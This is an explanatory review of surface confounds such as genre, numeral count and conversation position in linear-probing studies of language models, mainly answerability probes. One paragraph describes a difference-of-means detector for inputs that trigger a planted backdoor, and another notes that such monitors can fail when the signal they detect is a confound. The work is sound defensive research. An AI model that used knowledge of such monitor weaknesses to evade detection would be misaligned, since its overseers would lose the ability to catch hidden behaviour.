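# Surface Confounds in Probing Studies of Language Models

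## What a probe measures and how a confound enters

Probing is a method for studying the inner workings of language models. A researcher records some of the many intermediate values a model produces while processing a text, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first such studies, which probed for grammatical and semantic features of words, to about 2015. More recent work probes for truth, deception, answerability and logical validity, and much of it treats a high probe score as a sign that the model represents the property.

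A surface confound is a property of the text, such as length, that could also explain a probe's score. Suppose the false statements in a dataset are longer on average than the true ones. A probe can then separate the two groups by length alone, and its score may be as high as it would be if the model represented truth.

### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42; both are open models common in this research. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, or hidden state, at that layer and position. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats the model as divided at this point into a lower part that turns the input into the activation and an upper part that turns the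 activation into the output.

A probing study starts with labelled texts, say 1 for answerable questions and 0 for unanswerable ones. The researcher runs each text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and keeps one vector $h$ per text. Studies differ in which vector they keep. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the last token's vector from the last layer. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a text, at each of seven depths in the model. The researcher then trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest, called the held-out set. Burns and colleagues used 60% of their data for training and 40% for testing.

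A common choice of probe is logistic regression:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of label 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the predictions fit the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe is linear in the sense that it depends on $h$ only through a weighted sum.

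The other standard recipe is the difference of class means:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} h_i$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of training texts with each label. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other. A new text gets the score $w^\top h$, which measures how far its activation lies along the line between the two averages.

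Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on where one sets the threshold between the classes. AUROC does without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(h^+) > s(h^-)\big)$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the scores run backwards.

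Very simple directions can do well by this measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a model with a planted backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The detector was the difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers in a few prompts where an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Those prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet projection onto this direction identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

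### Decoding, representation and use

Researchers cite a high probe score as evidence for three different claims. The first is decodability, meaning that a simple function of the activations predicts the label on new texts of the same kind. The second is representation, meaning that the activations hold a signal for the target concept, which the label is supposed to stand for. The third is use, meaning that this signal helps determine the model's output.

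A probe's score directly shows only that a property is decodable from the activations, and even that conclusion needs some care. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, and it is why they proposed control tasks with random labels.

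The claim that a property can be decoded from activations is also weak. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts scientific talk of representation into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it carries information about. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex that fires at a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. Likewise, if the unanswerable questions in a dataset are also shorter, activations that differ between answerable and unanswerable questions carry information about both answerability and length. This level gives no basis for choosing one over the other as what the activations represent.

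Philosophers usually require more than a successful probe before they say that a model represents a property. Harding requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the second condition with a street map. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a person navigating with the map doesn't use that information, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. For truth in particular, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires coherence, uniformity across domains and use in addition to accuracy.

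These accounts count information as represented only if the model uses it. Many probing studies use the term in a weaker sense, and a workable test for that sense is whether the signal follows the concept in examples where the concept and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together.

The gap between decoding and use is easiest to see in small models. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences of nested brackets, which the models had to close in the right order. A probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but deleting the probe's directions from the activations did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket that needed closing lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared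 with about one point for a random position. The null result for depth is not conclusive, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place, as Barez and colleagues note, and Sharma and colleagues found signs that the depth and distance directions feed into the attention step.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a partial split between what a probe reads and what the model uses in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B. They broke a truth probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few simpler parts. They then switched features off while the model answered "True" or "False". Switching off features with a large weight in the probe but little influence on the model's answer flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features. Switching off features that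 ranked high on both counts flipped up to 27%. So the probe's direction contained some of what drove the answer, along with much that did not. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a sharper split, also in a Gemma model, where a readable direction failed to steer the output.

Some applications do not need the stronger claims. A monitor for backdoored inputs can rely on decodability alone, provided that the signal it detects stays correlated with the backdoor wherever the monitor runs. If that signal is a confound, the correlation may not hold on new inputs.

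### A cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time

A dataset might contain 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, with a numeral in 450 of the answerable ones and 50 of the unanswerable ones. The presence of a numeral is then a cue that agrees with the label in 900 of the 1,000 questions: the 450 answerable questions with a numeral and the 450 unanswerable questions without one.

Now suppose a probe's output depends on the numeral and on nothing else. On held-out questions from the same source it scores 90%. On data where numerals are equally common in both classes it scores 50%. Where the relation is reversed, so that the cue agrees with the label in only 10% of questions, it scores 10%. (Its AUROC is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the three cases.)

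Held-out accuracy cannot show that this probe relies on the confound, because a random split leaves the same 90% agreement in both the training half and the test half. Held-out data can reveal that a probe has memorised individual training items, but not that it relies on a regularity found throughout the dataset. Adding ten times as many questions from the same source would only make the estimate of the 90% figure more precise.

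Some arithmetic shows how little the measure depends on the items that matter. Let $r$ be the share of items on which cue and label agree, $a$ the probe's accuracy on those items, and $c$ its accuracy on the items where they conflict:

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,c$$

With $r = 0.9$, the conflicting items carry a weight of only 0.1. Three invented probes illustrate the consequence.

| Probe | $a$ | $c$ | Same source ($r=0.9$) | Independent ($r=0.5$) | Reversed ($r=0.1$) |
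|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Concept, with errors spread evenly | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixture of cue and concept | 100% | 50% | 95% | 75% | 55% |

The cue-only probe and the concept probe score equally well on held-out data. A mixture of the two scores higher than either, so a researcher who picks the probe with the best held-out score will choose one that relies on numerals. Its results on the 100 questions where the cue and the concept conflict would reveal this, but the average score hides them, and a researcher would have to suspect the cue before knowing to check those questions separately.

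Ordinary training tends to produce mixtures. Klein simulates this with activations of the form

$$h = T\,u + N\,v + \text{noise}$$

where $T$ is 1 if the target concept is present, $N$ is 1 if the cue is present (Klein calls it a nuisance), and $u$ and $v$ are directions of length one. Let them be at right angles. In the example above, 90% of the answerable questions have the cue and 10% of the unanswerable ones do, so the difference of means comes out as

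$$w = u + (0.9 - 0.1)\,v = u + 0.8\,v$$

A text then scores $T + 0.8N$, plus noise. Without the noise, every answerable question scores at least 1 and every unanswerable one at most 0.8, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for a score of $T$ alone. But adding a numeral moves the score by four fifths of the distance between the classes. In Klein's simulation, which included noise, the shift was about three quarters of that distance.

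Noise also affects some comparisons more than others. An answerable question with a numeral is 1.8 above an unanswerable one without, but an answerable question without a numeral is only 0.2 above an unanswerable one with a numeral. A moderate amount of noise will often reverse the order of the second pair but rarely that of the first, which is how a probe produces the pattern in the last row of the table.

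Klein found that pattern in real activations. The target was a restaurant review's opinion of the service, and the cue was its opinion of the food. The two agreed in 90% of the training data. The best probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.966, and 37 probes came within 0.01 of it. On reviews where the two opinions conflict, those 37 probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69. Nine of them were statistically equivalent to the best probe. For those nine, editing only the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the classes.

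Training on data that lacked the correlation eliminated most of this effect, but not all of it. The directions for food and service in these activations point partly the same way, and if $u$ and $v$ overlap, a probe along $u$ picks up some of $v$ no matter how well the training data is balanced. Klein also warns that a good score on conflicting items alone can be misleading, since a probe that outputs the exact opposite of the cue gets all of them right.

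### Where cues come from

The two classes often come from different sources. For example, a dataset might take its answerable questions from a school quiz book and its unanswerable ones from a web forum. The quiz questions are short and carefully edited, while the forum questions are rambling and contain typos. A probe that separates edited prose from casual prose will then score very well on "answerability". Answerability datasets are likely to have this problem because most ready-made collections contain few unanswerable questions.

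Drawing both classes from one source and editing half of the items solves that problem but can create another. If a researcher makes 500 word problems unsolvable by deleting a necessary sentence from each, every unsolvable problem also becomes one sentence shorter. Burns and colleagues' design had an obvious confound of this kind. They completed each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", so that one version was true and the other false, and the two activations therefore differed in the final word as well as in truth. To correct for this, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. This removes a constant offset between the groups but would not remove a trace of the final word that varies from item to item.

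Other cues correlate with the label even if the dataset's builder does nothing to introduce them. Questions about the future tend to contain the word "will" and also tend to have no known answer, so the word will correlate with the label in any fair sample of questions. In the Amazon reviews that Klein studied, a negation such as "not" or "never" appeared in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones.

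Klein's comparison suggests that probes absorb accidents of sampling at least as readily as long-standing associations like that one. First-person words have no natural link to sentiment and are about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%). After resampling had made each cue agree with the label 90% of the time, adding or removing a first-person word moved the typical score by 12% to 17% of the class gap, against 5% to 6% for negation, which has a strong link to sentiment. Some of that difference is an artefact, because rewriting "not good" as "bad" can sharpen the opinion and push the score in the opposite direction. Measured as an increase over training on uncorrelated data, the figures are closer, at 11 to 16 points for first person and 9 to 11 for negation. On both measures, the effect came from the make-up of the training set.

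The model's own output can also supply a cue. Suppose a researcher records activations at the end of the model's reply, and the model begins most replies to unanswerable questions with "Sorry". The probe can then succeed by detecting the apology, even if the researcher has carefully balanced the questions. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines a subtler case in chain-of-thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer. A probe placed just before the model names a candidate answer may succeed because that name is about to appear in the text, whether or not the model has settled on it. The paper recommends probing for the coming mention at the same position and checking that the answer signal survives the comparison. It also cautions that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

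### What counts as surface

For a language model, the surface form of a text is hard to separate from properties such as truth or answerability. The model receives only text, so anything it computes about those properties is based on words, numerals and their order.

The question "A train leaves at noon and travels at 80 km/h. When does it arrive?" is labeled unanswerable because a number, the distance, is missing. A model that detected this gap would have the ability that a study of answerability is designed to find, but its activations would still correlate with the count of numerals in the question.

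A counter responds to how many numerals a question contains, while a model that represents answerability responds to whether the given quantities are enough to work out the one the question asks for. Small changes to a question can distinguish the two. Adding the number of passengers to the train question raises the count without making the question answerable, and deleting that number from a solvable version lowers the count without changing the answer.

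*Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Typing errors in forum questions are clearly spurious by this standard. The missing distance is harder to classify. It makes the train question unanswerable, but "Who will win the election of 2060?" is unanswerable for reasons unrelated to missing quantities. The same cue can therefore be spurious for some items in a dataset and not for others.

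The same entanglement makes it hard to change a cue without changing the concept. Klein swapped the religious or sexual identity named in online comments, aiming to keep each comment's toxicity the same, and had two language models judge the results. Both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because the swap changed what the comment claimed. For instance, a complaint that a baker discriminated against a gay couple becomes a different accusation if the couple is straight.

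A correlation with some surface feature is not enough to dismiss a probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got the targeted property right in 79% of cases, against about 62% for classifiers that had the text but not the activations. The activations evidently contained information that those classifiers could not get from the wording. The comparison doesn't show whether that information was the capability itself or a subtler cue that word counts and sentence embeddings miss.

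## Answerability probes: question genre, missing numerals and position in a conversation

A linear probe can often detect whether a question is answerable even when the model goes on to invent an answer. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed this for reading comprehension in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three instruction-tuned models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, a passage and a question about it, and some passages did not contain the answer. For each of three datasets (SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue), they trained a logistic regression on 800 examples, using the last layer's activation at the first token of the model's reply.

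They measured success by F1, which combines the share of questions flagged as unanswerable that really are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' own replies scored between 6 and 46, because the models rarely declined to answer. The probes scored between 75 and 90. When the prompt included a line allowing for unanswerable questions, the models could often decline correctly, and their own scores rose to between 54 and 92. Most of the probes' scores barely changed.

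It is less clear how much of the probes' success came from answerability itself. The baseline classifier was trained on the first layer's embedding of the same token, which depends only on the token's identity. It scored 15 to 48, which suggests that the probes were not simply detecting the first word of the reply. But its input did not include the question or the passage, so its scores don't show whether the label could be predicted from their wording.

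F1 also depends on the mix of classes. Based on the number of questions in each test set, a rule that calls every question unanswerable would score about 67 on SQuAD 2.0, 57 on MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions. The probes' scores of 83 to 90 on SQuAD 2.0 and 75 to 78 on MuSiQue are therefore more convincing than their scores of about 86 to 87 on Natural Questions, which are only a small gain over this rule.

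Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the signal mattered to the model's behaviour. They removed from Flan-UL2's activations whatever linearly predicted answerability on SQuAD 2.0, and the F1 of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Something in the removed component evidently influenced whether the model declined. It need not have been answerability, since the procedure removes every linear trace of the label, including any cue that happens to go with it. (Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) instead choose a direction for passage questions by its effect on abstention.)

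### Three grounds of unanswerability

In these datasets, a question is unanswerable when the passage omits the answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, distinguish this case from two others, in which the question itself omits something or nobody knows the answer. They trained probes on two datasets for each of the three cases, using activations at the last prompt token from six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

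The questions that omit something came from two collections of maths problems, SUM and UMWP. The unanswerable problems in SUM are edited versions of solvable competition problems. An edit might delete a key fact, make it ambiguous or remove the question at the end.

They used MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 for passages that omit something. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by paying crowdworkers to write more than 50,000 questions that a given paragraph doesn't answer. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, which had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question is what the treaty was called. The paragraph never names the treaty, but a careless reader might answer with the Act.

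The remaining two, SelfAware and KUQ, contain questions that nobody can answer, such as questions about the future or unsolved problems. Researchers often call these known unknowns.

A model should abstain in all three cases, but the decision depends on different information in each. For a maths problem, the model must check whether the given quantities are enough to solve it. For a question about a passage, it must compare the question with the text. For a known unknown, it needs some information about the limits of human knowledge, and the question's wording may be complete. The available cues also differ, so evidence that a probe works in one case is little evidence that it works in the others.

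### Forum questions and quiz questions

The two classes in the SelfAware dataset come from different sources. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took the unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. They kept the 1,032 of 2,858 candidates that three annotators all judged unanswerable. One begins "Are we alone in the universe", and another is whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea. The 2,337 answerable questions came from three question-answering datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA.

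Yin and colleagues tried to match the classes by using a sentence encoder to pick the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. That should reduce differences in topic, but it can't remove the difference in genre between trivia and forum questions. Forum users ask "why", "would you rather" and "will we ever", whereas trivia writers ask for a name or a date.

In a 2026 experiment on this dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, a logistic regression on the activation at the last prompt token reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 97.4% by about layer 15 of 32. The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

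Kamiński and colleagues then showed how well a question's words alone predict whether it is answerable. They trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which weight each word in a text by how often it occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. The classifier uses no language model and ignores word order, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware.

It also reached 0.94 on KUQ. KUQ also combines answerable questions from factual quiz datasets with unanswerable ones written separately, so it is not an independent check on SelfAware. When Kamiński and colleagues trained the TF-IDF classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, it scored 0.89 to 0.91. Transfer between the two datasets is therefore not enough to show that a probe uses more than word counts.

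The probes did better than word counts, with an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware. Some of that lead could come from answerability, and some from syntax, punctuation and tone, which also differ between forums and quizzes. Vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the probes' performance, since they still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware without the part of the activations that TF-IDF features predict. It is unclear whether the remaining signal reflects answerability or subtler differences in genre.

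### Does the model know and fail to act?

The SelfAware results don't establish that the probe detects the model's recognition of unanswerability, or that abstaining was the right thing to do. Without both premises, the gap between 97.4% and 24.4% doesn't show that Llama knows a question has no answer and answers anyway.

On the first premise, a word-count classifier would show nearly the same gap as the probe. It separates SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions very well, while the model abstains on only a quarter of the unanswerable ones, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the model knows anything. The probe's accuracy is evidence of knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds what genre can explain.

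Two details of the Llama experiment make the genre explanation more plausible. The model abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27%), a slightly higher rate than on the unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answered also lay further towards the unanswerable end of the probe direction than those it declined, with average scores of −1.82 and −1.47 and a standard deviation of a little over 1 in each group. One would expect the opposite order if the direction measured recognition that no answer exists, but there is no reason to expect a measure of how much a question resembles a forum post to predict abstention.

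The behavioural evidence also has problems. A small language model labelled each reply as an answer or an abstention, and only 15 cases were checked by hand. Many of the "answerable" questions were written about a specific paragraph that SelfAware leaves out, so declining some of them may have been reasonable. A model can also reply sensibly to a question labelled unanswerable, such as whether it would prefer space or the deep sea, without saying that the question can't be answered.

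The reading has better support in mathematics. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on SUM and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on between 17% and 54% of the unanswerable problems. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked what was wrong with the problem, models that had failed to abstain could often explain it correctly. Probes trained on activations from the reasoning separated answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and most passed 80% accuracy by the end.

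Genre can't explain that result, because both versions of a problem come from the same source. The model's own output might, since by the end of its reasoning it may have written that the problem lacks enough information. This weakens the conclusion less than it would elsewhere, because such a remark is itself evidence that the model detected the flaw. It mainly makes the probe redundant. The signal also exists before any reasoning, since Kamiński and colleagues ran one of the same models on the prompt alone and got an AUROC of 0.871 on SUM.

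### Shortcuts in predicting a model's errors

Hallucination prediction is a related task with a similar weakness. A probe uses activations from before the model answers to predict whether the answer will be wrong. Researchers often treat success as evidence that the model can tell what it knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, asked how much of that success comes from the question alone.

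To find out, they passed each question through a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is several hundred times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B and holds little factual knowledge. They then trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict which questions LLaMA would get wrong. The classifier had no information about LLaMA's internal state, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

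A model's error rate depends on the subject of the question. In ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, LLaMA gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so recognising the domain is enough to predict many of its errors. The error rate also depends on the type of question, because a guess is right about half the time when there are two options but almost never when the question is open-ended.

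Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the test questions came from domains absent from the training set. The question-only classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and a probe on LLaMA's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The question alone therefore accounted for most of the original score, but the probe's lead roughly doubled on the new split. They use this lead to estimate the model's self-knowledge. The estimate may be too high, because the classifier's small encoder could miss features of a question that an 8-billion-parameter model detects.

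They also object to SelfAware as a test of self-knowledge. The dataset labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable regardless of what any model or person knows. A classifier can get this label right by recognising the kind of question, without any information about what the model knows.

### Missing numerals

In maths problems, the numerals are the obvious cue. For *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) wrote 50 pairs of short maths questions, each with an answerable version and one in which something undefined replaces a defined quantity. Some replacements are impossible operations, such as the square root of −169 in the real numbers, and others are objects that don't exist, such as the largest prime. A few are real-world quantities of uncertain value, such as the number of active volcanoes.

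Du didn't train a classifier on the labels. The score for a prompt $x$ is its distance from the average answerable prompt:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x,\, c)$$

Here $h_x$ is the last layer's activation averaged over the prompt's tokens, minus the average over all prompts in the run, and $c$ is the average of $h$ over the answerable maths prompts. Unanswerable prompts should lie further from $c$. On the 50 pairs, the AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.83 for Mistral 7B and 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In a separate analysis of 20 pairs, the two classes differed most at layer 2, 4 or 5, depending on the model, and about half as much at the last layer.

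The paper prints six of the maths pairs. Shortened slightly, with the numerals in each counted, they are:

| Answerable prompt | Numerals | Unanswerable partner | Numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times 19 | 2 | 17 times the current number of Jupiter's moons | 1 |
| The next prime after 29 | 1 | The next prime after the largest prime | 0 |
| π to 2 decimal places | 1 | π for a square | 0 |
| The sum of the first 10 natural numbers | 1 | The sum of all natural numbers from 1 to infinity | 1 |
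| The 6th Fibonacci number | 1 | The last Fibonacci number | 0 |
| The greatest common divisor of 24 and 36 | 2 | The greatest common divisor of π and √2 | 1 |

Comparing every answerable prompt with every unanswerable one gives 36 comparisons. The answerable prompt has more numerals in 24 of them, and the other 12 are ties, which count half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{24 + 12/2}{36} = \frac{30}{36} \approx 0.83$$

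So on these examples, counting numerals does about as well as the activations did on the full set. Du did not do this count, and it covers six illustrative pairs, not all 50. Counting could well do worse on the full set, since a question about the square root of −169 contains as many numerals as one about the square root of 169. But the calculation shows that matching the structure of two prompts does not by itself remove a cue as simple as the number of numerals.

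Du writes in the method description that the design rules out length, domain and surface form as confounds. But in the limitations section, Du acknowledges that the unanswerable prompts may have unusual wording in ways unrelated to answerability, and proposes controlling for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

Other results in the paper fit a surface explanation at least as well as the one Du prefers. In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable prompts lay closer to the average factual question than to the average maths question. Du takes this agreement as strong evidence that the signal reflects the structure of the input and is not peculiar to one model. It is, but the input includes the wording, which is the same for every model and could also explain the agreement. For example, a prompt about "the last Fibonacci number" has lost its numeral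 and reads more like a factual question.

The early peak is ambiguous. Activations in the first few layers mostly reflect the individual words, so averaging them over a prompt gives something similar to a word count. However, the difference between the classes rose sharply after the embedding layer, where the vectors encode only the identity of the words. If the difference came only from the number of numerals, most of it would probably have appeared in the embedding layer already.

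The score also has a statistical problem. Du appears to compute the average $c$ from all the answerable prompts, including the one being scored. Each answerable prompt then pulls the average slightly towards itself, while unanswerable prompts do not, so the score will tend to separate the groups even if the labels are random. Du's significance tests allow for this by recomputing the average each time they shuffle the labels, but the AUROC is not corrected. The effect appears in the ten factual pairs, such as the capital of France and the capital of France in 2050. Their AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71, although shuffled labels gave an equally large difference between the classes about 36% to 57% of the time. The bias should be smaller with 50 pairs, and the maths result was highly significant in all three models.

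Du and Hu (2026) used much stricter data in a follow-up, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, with 800 pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs of questions about Python code. They excluded questions about the largest prime and unknown real-world quantities, and kept only questions that a formal rule makes impossible to answer, such as 84 ÷ 0 or the inverse sine of 2. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.498 overall and between 0.47 and 0.53 within every category of question.

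Probes did better on this data than Du's distance score had on the original pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.939 over 11 models (range 0.84 to 0.99). Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, since the AUROC was only 0.61 for separating hard from easy problems, compared with 0.96 for separating impossible from possible ones. In a pilot on three models, the signal peaked in the middle layers. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it reached 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and fell to 0.845 at the last layer. This later peak can't be attributed to the cleaner data alone, because the probes and token positions also differ from those in the earlier study. But one would expect it if the signal now took more computation than spotting a missing numeral.

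These results make a pure numeral count an unlikely explanation for maths probes in general, but they don't exclude every lexical cue. Du and Hu rule out length, difficulty, a few easy categories, model size and a general unanswerability signal, none of which covers vocabulary. A probe could still identify many of the impossible questions from a zero or a minus sign. In 84 ÷ 0, the zero is also the reason the question has no answer, so it makes little sense to call it spurious. The useful comparison would be with 0 ÷ 84, which contains the same symbols and has an answer.

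Du and Hu also suggest a version of the "knows but does not act" account for these questions, in which the models detect impossibility but the signal doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing. Their probe direction is almost at right angles to the direction that governs refusal of harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087. Their case is much stronger than the one from SelfAware because they matched the two classes closely and because adding the direction changed the behaviour of several models.

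### Position in a conversation

In a dialogue, a user may reveal a task bit by bit, and a model has to judge when it has enough information to answer. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations to study this. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model must work out how much she raises. The user gives these four facts in separate turns. The conversation counts as underspecified after each turn until the model has all four, and as answerable from then on. This gives 1,661 labelled points across the dataset.

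Position in a conversation is almost bound to be a cue to answerability, because conversations start out underspecified and end up answerable. Kamiński and colleagues weakened the link by supplying all the necessary information early in 21% of the conversations. Even so, a score based only on how far through its conversation each point came had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.925 to 0.935 for probes trained on the dialogues.

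Comparing only points with the same turn number removes most of this advantage. On turns 2 to 4, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the model, while a TF-IDF classifier trained on the user's messages averaged 0.79. So there is no sign that the probes captured anything about answerability beyond what can be predicted from the user's words.

Relative position still has some influence in that comparison, since the third turn of three is more likely to complete the task than the third turn of five. Relative position scored 0.70, 0.88 and 0.86 on turns 2, 3 and 4. A model can't use this cue directly, because it has no access to the number of turns still to come. It could estimate from the content how much information such a task usually needs, and Kamiński and colleagues note that the probes' results are consistent with this. Making that estimate would be close to judging answerability,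 so this cue is harder to dismiss than turn count alone.

In one run of the muffin conversation, where the user answered the model's questions, the probe's estimate that the task was underspecified fell from 0.995 after the user gave the number of trays to 0.793 after the muffins per tray and 0.345 after the price. It then rose to 0.403 when the donation completed the task. The probe therefore wrongly rated the complete conversation as slightly more underspecified than the version missing the donation. One conversation is weak evidence, but a probe that mainly tracked how much the user had said would make mistakes like this. The task is also hard because, before the final turn, the only hint that Maria keeps some muffins back is the phrase "the muffins I do sell".

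Probes trained on single questions did not generalize to the dialogues. At the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, they scored between 0.20 (a largely reversed ranking) and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. They scored higher in the first layer or two, at 0.77 to 0.85, which Kamiński and colleagues attribute partly to surface features. In 74% to 98% of conversations, these probes indicated too early, typically by one or two turns, that the model had enough information.

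Kamiński and colleagues also used the dialogue probes to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came at points where information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random times. But using the probe significantly increased the number of tasks completed in only two of four cases, and significantly reduced it in one. Using the true labels instead of the probe raised success by at most 8 percentage points, so better detection would not have helped much.

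### Signals that transfer

The best evidence for a real answerability signal comes from the same study. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them without retraining on another whose unanswerable questions lack an answer for the same reason. Across all six models and both directions of transfer, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths datasets and 0.77 to 0.90 between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The result for the two passage datasets repeats the 2023 finding on much newer models.

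Word counts can't explain this. The TF-IDF classifier scored 44 to 72 AUROC points below the probes on the maths and passage datasets, and well below chance on SUM.

Transfer between the two passage datasets is especially informative because they differ in where a surface cue could lie. In SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote new questions about existing paragraphs, so any cue is likely to be in the questions. In a sample of 100 questions, the writers had swapped a name or date in 21%, used an antonym in 20%, and added or removed a negation in 9%. In the version of MuSiQue that Kamiński and colleagues used, every question appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that lacks a necessary paragraph, so any cue must involve the passage. A probe that had learned the habits of SQuAD's question writers would therefore gain nothing from them on MuSiQue.

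Both datasets contain a mismatch between question and passage. This is close to the target concept, but a shallow form of mismatch might be enough to explain the transfer. Swapping a name in the question, or removing the relevant paragraph from the passage, will often reduce the number of words they share. A TF-IDF classifier would miss this because it registers which words occur in the whole text, not which occur in both parts. Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted relevant questions so that word overlap would not reveal which ones were answerable, but relevance only limits this cue. A baseline that counted shared words would show how much of the transfer word overlap explains.

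Transfer between different grounds is much less reliable. With the layer chosen on four of the datasets, probes transferred between maths and SQuAD 2.0 scored from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding the other two datasets changed the chosen layer in three models and widened the range to 0.38 to 0.94. Between maths and MuSiQue, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. A study that reported only one model at one layer could have found either strong or poor transfer, depending on the model and layer.

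Probes trained on SelfAware scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on SUM, close to guessing, despite their near-perfect score on SelfAware. The models may represent "nobody knows this" separately from "this problem is missing a number", or the probes may have learned genre, which doesn't help with maths problems. Kamiński and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by controlling for vocabulary, changing the layer and rescaling the activations, and each change removed the apparent separation in some of the models. They leave the question unresolved and say that settling it would require building a set of known unknowns whose answerable questions use the same kind of language as the unanswerable ones.

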